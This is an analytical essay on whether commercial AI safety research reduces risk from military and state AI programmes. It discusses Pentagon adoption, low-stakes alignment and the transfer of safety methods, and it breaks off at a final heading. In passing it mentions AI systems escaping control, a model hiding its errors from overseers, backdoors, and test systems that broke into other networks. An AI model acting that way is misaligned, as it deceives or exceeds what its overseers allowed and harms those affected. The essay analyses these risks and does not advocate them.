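# Can safety research on commercial AI reduce the risk from military and strategic AI programmes?

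## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

AI safety research is technical work that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, to test whether they do, or to limit the harm when they do not. Most of it is done on commercial systems, meaning the chatbots, coding assistants and agents that companies sell to the public. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and governments also build and use advanced AI, in competition with rivals and partly in secret. Researchers disagree about whether work on commercial systems lowers the risk from these state programmes. Some argue that it does, because soldiers and office workers increasingly use the same models. Others argue that it only improves commercial systems, which are already safer, and leaves the dangerous state programmes unchanged.

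In this debate, "risk" means the chance of a disaster that affects a whole society or more. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how to run a centralised effort to build advanced AI, names several sources: people who misuse models, for instance to develop a new biological weapon; powerful, goal-directed systems that escape human control; and shifts in the balance of power that lead to military escalation.

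### Commercial development and strategic programmes

In commercial development, companies build and sell AI systems for general use. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is an example. Its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When ChatGPT gets a recipe or a contract clause wrong, the mistake usually affects one customer, and OpenAI can correct the model in a later round of training.

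A strategic programme is a military, intelligence or state-directed effort to build or use advanced AI for advantage over rivals. The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, described one in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and launched seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (systems that carry out series of actions by themselves) for work ranging from planning a campaign to executing a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives some three million military and civilian staff access to company-built models. Further efforts are listed in a classified annex. Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a system does and what people intend it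 to do.

The office in charge of these projects has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The name follows a presidential order of September 2026 that directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change does not mark a technical milestone.

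Commercial AI and strategic AI programmes overlap. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that in August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the GenAI.mil portal, which already offered Google's Gemini. ChatGPT is therefore both a commercial product and part of a strategic programme. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define an AI system as military if a state's armed forces develop, operate or use it. That is a sensible test, though "strategic programme" also covers intelligence agencies and civilian projects that a state directs. A strategic programme may use the same software as a commercial one, but it differs in its purpose and in who decides how much risk to accept.

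### What counts as safety research

Some safety researchers change the model itself, for example by training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Others look for faults, either by attacking a system to see how it fails (red-teaming) or by trying to reverse-engineer a neural network into parts that a human can understand (interpretability research). Still others assume that faults will remain and build defences around the model, such as a monitor that halts an agent when it steps outside its task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites work on subjects as varied as safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), audits, defences against hidden "backdoors" in language models, and watermarks for AI-generated content.

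Export controls, treaties and procurement rules are not safety research in this sense, although they may depend on it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a similar distinction between "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and a test of success, and "wicked" ones, which shift as people work on them. On loss of control, they class making current AIs follow instructions as tame, and steering a large population of AIs that rapidly redesign their successors as wicked. They conclude that managing AI risk is not primarily a technical challenge. If they are right, that limits what any laboratory result can do in a company or a ministry.

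Some research improves both safety and capability. For example, a model that follows instructions more faithfully is safer for its user but also more useful to a military.

### Three things called "low-stakes"

People who doubt the value of commercial safety research often say it deals with low-stakes AI. "Low-stakes AI" has at least three meanings, and an argument that switches between them will be flawed.

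It can describe a domain where failures are mild. A consumer chatbot that recommends a closed restaurant has done little harm.

It can describe a subject that draws little political attention, however much harm the subject could cause. Hegseth's memorandum bars models with "ideological" tuning and orders benchmarks for objectivity, so a defence secretary has addressed the tone of chatbots, which poses little physical danger by most measures. A fault in the software that filters radar data could do far more damage but may never get that attention.

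The technical meaning of "low-stakes" comes from *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. That period has to be much longer than the time developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. The condition is demanding and rules out, for instance, any AI system that could quickly corrupt its own training process or take control of resources from humans. When the condition holds, developers don't need to foresee every problem. The system may behave badly for a while when it meets a new kind of input, but it improves as developers train it on the new data, and the total harm is small because each decision matters little.

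His formal version runs as follows. An AI receives inputs and produces outputs over T steps. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and then acts as a fully aligned system would at every later step. Let ρ be the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, which is the most that one decision can cost. Let k be the latency, the number of steps that pass before the developers can train on what happened at a given step. The low-stakes goal is for the AI to achieve a total utility within

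O(ρk√T)

of what an aligned model would achieve, where O( ) means "up to a constant factor". If the system runs for four times as long, the permitted total loss doubles, so the loss per decision halves. The bound is informative only when ρk, the damage that the system can do before retraining catches up with it, is small beside the total value at stake.

Because Uₜ already assumes good behaviour after step t, the losses from separate steps do not overlap, and the total shortfall is the sum over all steps of Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ), where y*ₜ is the aligned model's output and yₜ the actual one. If the training objective measures Uₜ correctly, ordinary training pushes this sum down. For convex objectives (bowl-shaped ones, where any local minimum is also the lowest point), the sum provably grows no faster than √T. Christiano concedes that the objectives of neural networks are not convex, but offers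 heuristic reasons to expect similar behaviour. For real systems, this bound is therefore well motivated but unproven.

He does not claim that low-stakes situations are safe. Even if safeguards allowed only small, slow changes, the world might still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which the humans in charge understand.

In the technical sense, both commercial and military uses of AI can be low-stakes or high-stakes. A military office that uses a language model to sort travel claims is in a low-stakes setting. An early-warning system for missiles is not, because one false alarm could start a war, which makes ρ enormous. Secrecy can also increase k. If a model runs on a classified network and its developer cannot see the failures, retraining takes longer, so ρk grows even when no single decision has become more dangerous. A company that sells to consumers may also be outside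 the low-stakes setting if its agents can write and run code on the open internet.

### Three meanings of "constrain"

People also ask whether safety research can "constrain" a strategic programme, and they may have quite different outcomes in mind.

One way to reduce the risk from a military AI programme is to make its systems safer. The generals pursue the same goals at the same speed, but their AI agents are less likely to misread an order. Another is for the programme's leaders to accept less risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors give an example from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Some of its scientists feared that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what probability would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and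 the test went ahead. Compton's limit would have stopped the test if the calculated risk had been above it, but it did not make the bomb itself safer.

The remaining meaning is that the programme slows down or stops, because its leaders choose to, a law or treaty requires them to, or a rival sabotages it. Racing means developing AI at full speed, and pacing means holding capability close to what safety knowledge can handle.

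These outcomes can conflict. If a government is going slowly because its systems are unreliable, research that makes them safer by making them more reliable may also speed up the programme.

### The argument for a link

A link is any causal path by which safety research on commercial AI changes the risk from a strategic programme, for better or worse. The most direct argument that a helpful link exists has five premises:

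1. Strategic programmes use commercial models, or methods that came from commercial work.
2. The safety methods still work there.
3. The programme adopts them.
4. It does not offset the gain by taking more risk.
5. The effect that remains is large enough to matter.

The premise about shared models is the best supported, at least for the United States. Hegseth ordered his department to get vendors' newest models to its users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a guide for programme managers by a serving naval officer, treats the 30-day rule as a requirement they must meet. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add a structural reason in their paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where they argue that the civilian and military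 applications of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

Whether safety methods developed for commercial AI work in military systems is a question of transfer, which means that a method or property continues to hold when the model, the task or the setting changes. Fujimoto and Benz partly support the argument that they do. They expect military AI systems to have the same weaknesses as any other AI system, which makes it reasonable to look for remedies in commercial safety research. But the same remedies may not work, and they also judge that current safety methods cannot guarantee reliable behaviour from frontier models in military use, where the system must cope with the strategic moves of other states. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, makes the sharper criticism that organisations using foundation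 models (large general-purpose models) for intelligence, surveillance and targeting have yet to back up their claims that the systems are safe and fit for the job.

Adoption depends on the safety tax, meaning the performance, time or money that a user gives up by applying a safety method. Hegseth's memorandum suggests little willingness to accept it. He lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and he created a monthly board with authority to waive requirements that no statute imposes. Safety properties that are built into a model can still reach the military customer. If a company trains its model to be honest about its own mistakes, the customer receives that training along with the model and would have to make an effort to remove it. But the customer can decline to install a monitoring tool that slows every query. The premise is therefore more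 likely to hold for built-in properties than for optional ones. Refusals are an exception, because the memorandum demands models free of usage limits that might block lawful military applications.

The premise about offsetting concerns risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk because an action has become safer. The last premise concerns the size of the effect. Safety research may reduce the risk, but by too little to justify the effort, or by less than the same money and talent would if devoted to arms control.

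The argument needs all five premises to hold. If, for illustration, each has a four in five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion more likely false than true. In practice, most of the premises hold to a degree that depends on the method. Models may carry over well and monitoring badly, for example, so a single yes or no for all safety research would hide most of what matters.

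### Routes that need no transfer of methods

Safety research could also affect a strategic programme that never touches a commercial model or uses a commercial method.

Safety research on commercial AI may change leaders' beliefs about AI. If company researchers publicly show that a model hides its errors from its overseers, a minister who reads about it may trust his own systems less, even if they have a different design. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whatever the technology can really do. But a leader may move faster if a few reassuring results persuade him that the control problem is nearly solved.

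Safety research can also reach military programmes through laws and contracts. A legislature can require a test by law once someone has invented it, and a company can attach conditions to a sale. Buyers can resist these conditions, as Hegseth did when he gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services.

Rivals may also agree on limits, but only if each can check that the other complies. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI does not yet have an equivalent of the physical measurements that nuclear inspectors rely on. They consider interpretability too immature to provide evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Research that closed this gap would be useful to both sides even if neither adopted the other's models. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to enforce standards such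 as watermarks, distinct hardware or particular safety protocols, so that outsiders could tell military systems from civilian ones.

The last two premises of the direct argument apply to all of these routes. A leader may still use the added safety to move faster, and the effect may still be small.

### The argument against

The opposing argument is that most of the risk lies in strategic programmes, that competition determines how much risk those programmes take, and that secrecy keeps outside work from reaching them. If so, safety research on commercial AI can reduce only the smaller part of the risk.

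The claim that most of the risk lies with states is a forecast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be mainly a matter of national security, and that the core research team would be in a secure location by 2026 to 2028. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* objects that his premises would also imply a Manhattan Project for electricity, which was powerful, quick to spread and essential to armies, yet no government ran one. In mid-2025 *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* still described a lack of state involvement in AI development, in contrast with nuclear weapons and space exploration. Hegseth's later memorandum is a large step towards state use, but it relies on vendors for frontier models, which the companies still train.

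The division between commercial and strategic programmes could change quickly. *Whether governments will control AGI is important* argues that existing laws appear adequate for a government to take control of AGI as a military technology. If that happened, a commercial laboratory could become part of a strategic programme and keep its staff and safety methods. None of these writers measures how the risk divides between companies and states, and the premise remains a judgement about the future.

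The claim that competition determines the level of risk has the best-developed support. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They argue that if falling behind a rival seems unacceptable, officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. They argue from analogy and incentives, without a survey or experiment, but the memorandum's line about imperfect alignment shows that at least one government has put the same kind of reasoning in writing.

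Whether safety research can lower the final risk depends on how strongly one reads the word "sets". On the strong reading it cannot, because leaders tolerate a fixed level of risk and use up any gain in safety by going faster. On the weak reading, competition adds to the risk from the technology itself, so safer technology still lowers the final risk. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that, without coordination between states, a government's decision to start fully automated AI research will depend on the probability of losing control. If so, findings about that probability have some influence on the decision, though a finding that it is low could prompt a government to start.

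Companies, like states, compete with one another. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI dangers, defines a race as one between "AI developers or state-like actors", as quoted in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025). Miles Brundage, in his paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, says that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. If fierce competition were a reason to dismiss safety research, it would also be a reason to dismiss much of the research done inside companies.

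Secrecy is the weakest of the three premises as it stands. The American programme does keep a lot secret. After the Super Intelligence Office redesigned its website, Vincent found only two officials on its leadership page, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. But this secrecy mostly stops information from getting out. Engineers with security clearances can read published papers, and the 30-day rule exists to bring in outside models. Outsiders can't see how their methods perform inside the programme, so they lose the chance to repair them. A programme that secretly trained its own models from scratch would fit the premise better than the American one does.

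Supporters of the claim that most of the risk lies in strategic programmes may not welcome its implication that even a weak link between commercial safety research and those programmes is valuable. If they are right, a small proportional cut in the strategic risk can outweigh a large one in the smaller risk from commercial AI.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the link. The figures are illustrative and estimate nothing. Suppose that over some fixed period commercial development has a 4% chance of causing a disaster and a strategic programme a 10% chance, and that the two are independent. Disaster fails to occur only if both avoid it, so the total risk is

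1 − (1 − 0.04) × (1 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.864 = 13.6%.

| Case | Commercial risk | Strategic risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 10% | 13.6% |
| Safety research halves the commercial risk only | 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| The strategic risk also falls by a quarter | 2% | 7.5% | 9.35% |
| The strategic programme takes more risk instead | 2% | 12% | 13.8% |

Halving the commercial risk would be a great success for the researchers, but it lowers the total risk by only 1.8 percentage points. Even abolishing the commercial risk would leave a total of 10%. If the methods also reach the strategic programme and cut its risk by a quarter, the total falls by a further 2.45 points, more than it fell from halving the commercial risk, even though a quarter is a smaller proportional cut. If the programme instead responds by taking greater risks, and its own risk rises to 12%, the total ends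 up slightly higher than if nobody had done the research. The benefit of halving the commercial risk disappears once the strategic risk reaches about 11.8%, a rise of less than two points.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the strategic programme is the more dangerous of the two. If commercial development instead carries the 10% risk and the strategic programme the 4%, halving the commercial risk lowers the total from 13.6% to 8.8%. The strategic risk would then have to more than double, to about 9%, to cancel that reduction. Someone who thinks companies are the main source of danger can therefore support commercial safety research without settling whether it reaches the military.

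The other doubtful assumption is that the two risks are independent. If the military uses the same model as the public, one hidden flaw could cause both disasters. In the extreme case, where every sequence of events that causes a commercial disaster also causes a strategic one, the original figures give a total risk of 10%. Halving only the commercial risk would leave the total at 10%. The total would fall only if the fix also reached the military's copy of the model.

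## How far military AI depends on commercial models

When a company fixes a fault in its model, armed forces benefit only if their software resembles that model. They can get AI in four ways, each of which includes a different share of the companies' safety work.

| How the military gets its AI | Safety work it inherits | Safety work it loses |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the public model with the public safeguards | Safety training, filters, company monitoring and later repairs | None, though the company may never have tested the model on military tasks |
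| It uses the same model with altered safeguards | Most of what the company trained into the model, and most test results from before release | The refusals and filters that the buyer wants changed, and often the company's view of failures |
| It retrains the model on military data | A starting point with safety training, and the company's test methods | The assurance from earlier tests, and possibly some trained behaviour |
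| It builds a separate model in secret | Published research, open-source tools and the knowledge of the people it hires | All the training, testing and repair that companies did on their own models |

Safety training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Companies also add filters that screen questions and answers, and employ staff who watch for abuse and repair faults. An exact copy of the model on a military server has the same weights, but it has the filters only if the buyer wants them, and the company's staff can watch it only if the buyer gives them access.

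### A policy of buying from companies

American policy is to buy military AI models from companies. In his January memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth described military AI as a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", and he planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into the industry. He said the country's advantages include its computing power, model innovation, capital markets and two decades of data from military and intelligence operations. Of these, only the data belongs to the armed forces, which depend on companies for models.

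Hegseth also ordered programme managers to design systems whose components they can replace at commercial speed. Officials are to rank many of the department's AI projects by speed and impact, and to base future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their mission. The unclassified text sets no measure of accidents.

He told commanders to put speed first, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. A safety researcher would naturally take it to mean AI alignment, but the line comes in a passage about cycle times and adoption rates, so he may have meant coordination between offices.

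The department has been slower than Hegseth wanted. OpenAI published *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* on 9 February 2026, but the department's staff did not get ChatGPT on the portal until 31 August, almost seven months later. The 30-day limit applies to new models from vendors, and a vendor's first entry to a military network may well take longer than an update. Still, the delay suggests that military users may sometimes work with an older model than the public does, without the latest safety fixes or capabilities.

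### What the GenAI.mil numbers show

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. According to the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026) put the total at 1.7 million by early July. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave the same total and said that about half a million of those people used generative AI almost every day (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham 2026), published that same week, attributes the figure in its title to another official. A portal can't have more users in one week than it has had in total, so either the officials were counting differently or one of them had an old figure.

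Mazol said that at the start of the second Trump administration, roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, and they relied on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The department had therefore tried building its own models, at least on a small scale. Commercial models then reached about twenty times as many people.

Most of this use is office work. Vincent reported that ChatGPT Mil, the military version, supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, and lets users automate tasks such as filling in travel forms. The three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The user counts therefore provide almost no evidence about the use of AI in targeting or nuclear warning.

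Officials also disagree about how capable the portal is. The department claimed in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous official said they could not build agents on GenAI.mil at all, but did four hours' worth of government work in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The department and the official may mean different things by "agent", which can refer to a saved set of instructions for a chatbot or to much more complex software that acts by itself.

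ChatGPT Mil is a commercial model running in a modified environment. If that environment prevents OpenAI from seeing military conversations, the company can still fix any fault that also appears in civilian use, but a fault that appears only in military use may last much longer.

### Commercial models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early press reports, such as DW's, counted seven. The companies are to deploy their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified information, "for lawful operational use". That wording appears to set no limits beyond the law. OpenAI says its contracts go further and exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions,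 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The list shows that the military depends on commercial firms for more than models. Nvidia designs the chips that most companies use to train their AI, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out data centres. A government that wanted to train its own frontier model would probably still need several of these firms.

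Commercial models were already used in classified work before the May agreements. Anthropic's Claude was the first to pass the Pentagon's security checks, in late 2024, and for some time was the only large language model publicly known to be used in such work, according to Scientific American. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the magazine that staff used it much like a chatbot. It ran on top of existing software, and nobody had connected it to anything that could fire a weapon. That restriction is a safeguard, but it comes from how the armed forces set up their software, so they can remove it without changing the model.

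Soldiers also use commercial models through other software. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), renamed the Super Intelligence Office in 2026, announced that it was providing access to them through the Maven Smart System and Advana, a data platform. An analyst using Maven may not know which company's model, or which version of it, produced a summary.

The best test of dependence came when the department fell out with Anthropic over limits on how Claude could be used and had to replace it. In March Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was working to develop alternatives. Stanley said that the department was bringing several models into "government-owned environments". eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute* quotes him more fully. This could mean that the Pentagon would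 run companies' models on its own servers or, as some readers took it, that it would build its own models. Later events support the first reading. Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of research, told Vincent and other reporters that by September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other commercial vendors. He said that users of Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both, though as a party to the dispute he had reason to praise the replacements. If the department had had a comparable model of its own, it would probably have used it then.

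Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The department now depends heavily on the AI industry but much less on any single company, so a safety technique is more likely to reach military systems if all the leading companies adopt it. For example, if they all train their models to admit uncertainty, the armed forces will get that property whichever vendor they choose, but if only one company does so and its model is slower as a result, officials can switch to a competitor within months.

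US Cyber Command is building its systems so that operators can swap models regardless of vendor or country of origin, and its chief AI officer mentioned a Chinese open-source model as a possible choice, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it where its developer cannot observe it. An American unit that used a Chinese model would inherit the Chinese developer's safety training, except for any that had been removed.

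### Retrained copies and battlefield models

Until recently, military models could read classified documents but were not trained on them. The Pentagon has discussed changing this. The Decoder described a plan in which companies would train a copy of a model inside an accredited data centre, using material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need security clearance to see it. Before starting, the department intended to test how well models performed after training on unclassified data.

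Retraining changes the weights, so test results for the public model no longer apply to the military copy. The company can repeat its tests if enough of its staff have clearance, but academics and independent auditors normally cannot. Retraining on secret reports could also create a new risk, because the model may reveal them to users who lack permission to read them. The Decoder described a plan for such training, but it is unclear whether any company has yet trained a frontier model on classified data. Officials and journalists already speak of "military-tuned" models, but that phrase can mean anything from new instructions to new weights.

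Weapons are a partial exception to this dependence. Defense One (2026) pointed out that the leading commercial models need a connection to the cloud, which troops at the front may lose and which an autonomous weapon cannot rely on. Start-ups are building smaller models for military use instead. A drone's target-recognition software does not share ChatGPT's weights, so safety work on ChatGPT will not carry over to it automatically, although engineers may borrow methods such as red-teaming. These smaller models are far less capable in general than frontier models, and the dangers they pose come mainly from the weapons they control.

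### China's route from civilian to military AI

China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined its results in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers remained important, but many suppliers were young companies that reported no state ownership.

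Reuters documented an example of retraining in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024). Researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, took an early version of Llama, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, and trained it further on military dialogues. They intended the resulting model, ChatBIT, for gathering and processing intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. The case shows that an American company's model, with whatever safety training it contained, can end up in a rival's military laboratory. It does not show that Chinese officers used ChatBIT in operations, and the model was small and well behind the best of its time.

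Chinese models have since become good enough to make such borrowing less necessary. In October 2025 Reuters reported on about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models openly. Tenders show what a unit wants to buy, but not how well the purchase works or what the army buys through classified channels.

The armed forces of both China and the United States adopt commercial AI, though the evidence for China is much thinner. In China, however, the safety work that comes with it is increasingly done by DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. American safety research would affect the PLA mainly if those developers read and applied it.

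### Proposals for a state-run project

Commercial safety research would have the least influence on strategic AI if a state developed frontier models in a secret project. The best-known American proposal for a state project is in the November 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. The report recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI ahead of rivals.

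The commission's proposal resembled the original Manhattan Project less than its name suggests. The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating for defence orders. Companies would still have done much of the work. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses the contrast with the 1940s, when the government started the atomic project, supervised it throughout and controlled the technology afterwards. A programme of contracts would probably have kept using the companies' staff, models and safety methods, at least at first.

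*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions that make a race to build superintelligence look necessary also make it self-defeating. The paper grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. A rival that expects to lose then has a strong reason to sabotage the leader's project, or even to go to war, before the leader finishes. Haste also makes the developers more likely to lose control of the system. If they keep control, the government that owns it could become too powerful for courts, voters or a legislature to restrain.

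Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint to a race but will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma governments face depends on how they rate the dangers. If officials think that loss of control is very unlikely and that their side would win, racing may look better to them even when the rival holds back. The argument gives governments a reason to avoid a crash programme, but it is not evidence of whether any government has started one.

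Officials have continued to use the comparison. Adam Tooze, in a column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, notes that the White House linked its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and he rejects the analogy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. According to Hegseth's memorandum, the Genesis Mission is developing a computing platform for science and technology, which the armed forces are to use. The platform gives the state more computing power of its own, but it is not evidence that the state is training a rival to ChatGPT.

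### Signs of a separate frontier programme

The Pentagon's public statements and contracts from 2026 show it buying frontier models and do not mention a secret programme to develop them. Stanley spoke of "sovereign Super Intelligence" when his office changed its name, but the phrase could equally describe American companies' models running on government servers or a system built by the state. The department also said that the office's existing programmes would continue as before, according to ExecutiveGov.

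Stanley also spoke about computing power at the September conference that Harper covered. "We don't have the capacity," he said, and he wanted the department to choose smaller models where they were good enough. A department that struggles to run its existing models seems unlikely to train a new frontier model, which requires far more computing power in one place. But a secret programme might have its own data centre, or rent one under a classified contract, and Stanley would not have mentioned it in public.

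How strongly this silence counts as evidence against a secret frontier programme depends on how well a government could hide one. As an illustration, someone who starts with a 10% belief that such a programme exists should lower it to about 5% if the programme would have a 50% chance of leaving public traces and none appear. If the chance of traces is only 10%, the belief should fall only to about 9%. The original Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and stayed hidden from the public until 1945. A secret frontier AI programme today would need many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and some of a small group of well-known researchers, so it should be harder to hide. The higher chance of traces therefore seems more realistic for an American programme, though nobody has measured it. Outsiders would have less to go on for a Chinese one.

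Secrecy also covers much of the AI that governments admit to using. Hegseth's classified annex contains further initiatives whose nature is unknown. Mazol said that frontier models would go into special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with top-secret clearance. The public doesn't know which safeguards the companies changed for these systems, whether anyone retrained the weights, or how often the models fail. In July 2026 Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticised the department for telling Congress and the public too little about how it uses these tools. A former military official told Vincent in November that without transparency there was a real risk of misuse. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that the companies also have trouble checking whether the Pentagon keeps to the agreed terms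 of use.

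## Whether safety methods still work in military use

A company's safety results hold for a military user only if the conditions that produced them stay roughly the same. The most important conditions are the model's weights, any later training, the kind of input it handles, what counts as good conduct, and the chance to correct errors after they occur.

### What has to stay the same

Suppose an airline uses a commercial language model to answer questions about baggage and issue refunds, and a defence ministry uses the same model in a system that proposes targets and advises leaders during a crisis.

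If a defence ministry runs an exact copy of a commercial model, it gets everything the company trained into the weights, including the faults. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) warn in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that commercial and military models are poorly separated. An attacker who tampers with the data or weights of a public model could therefore also affect the military systems that use it.

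If the ministry retrains its copy on intelligence reports, the company's test results no longer apply.

A model's inputs change when it moves from commercial to military use, even if its weights stay the same. An airline's AI agent answers similar questions thousands of times a day, and few customers try to trick it. A model advising on a nuclear crisis works from satellite images, intercepted messages and translated speeches, some of which an enemy may have planted. Real nuclear crises are also too rare to provide many test examples.

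The ministry also has a different idea of good conduct. The airline wants an agent that is honest with everyone and refuses to help anyone hurt people. A targeting system has to be honest with its commander, but it may have to help deceive the enemy, and it must keep secrets from colleagues who lack clearance. Its purpose is to help hurt people within the laws of war, so a blanket refusal to assist violence would make it useless. If engineers remove that refusal, they need another way to make the system reject unlawful strikes, and the airline's tests don't measure whether that replacement works.

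Finally, the airline can reverse a mistaken refund. The ministry can't reverse a missile strike.

### When the first error is the disaster

Much commercial safety work depends on finding errors while a model is in use and retraining the model to avoid them. Suppose the airline's agent makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 1,000, handles 10,000 conversations a day, and is corrected after 30 days. It will have made about 300 serious mistakes by then. The airline can compensate those customers, and the engineers have 300 examples to learn from.

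If leaders consult the crisis adviser ten times a year and it has the same error rate, the chance of at least one serious error in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. On average, the engineers would wait a century to see one such error, and that error could start a war. The crisis adviser is therefore outside Christiano's low-stakes setting, in which a small number of decisions cannot do great harm.

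Targeting falls between these cases. Armies choose targets often enough to learn from their mistakes, but each mistake can kill many people. During the 2026 war with Iran, a US missile strike on an elementary school killed more than 150 people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that the armed forces had missed a note identifying one target as a school. Critics blamed AI, but former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The strike is therefore poor evidence that AI fails at targeting, but it does show how little correcting an error afterwards can achieve, whoever made it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.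 He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, which suggests that few specialists remain to catch a machine's mistakes.

When real errors would do too much harm, developers have to learn from near misses, exercises and simulations instead. This works only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both. Tests can also cause harm themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their systems broke into other organisations' networks during internal testing (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*).

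### What retraining can do to a safe model

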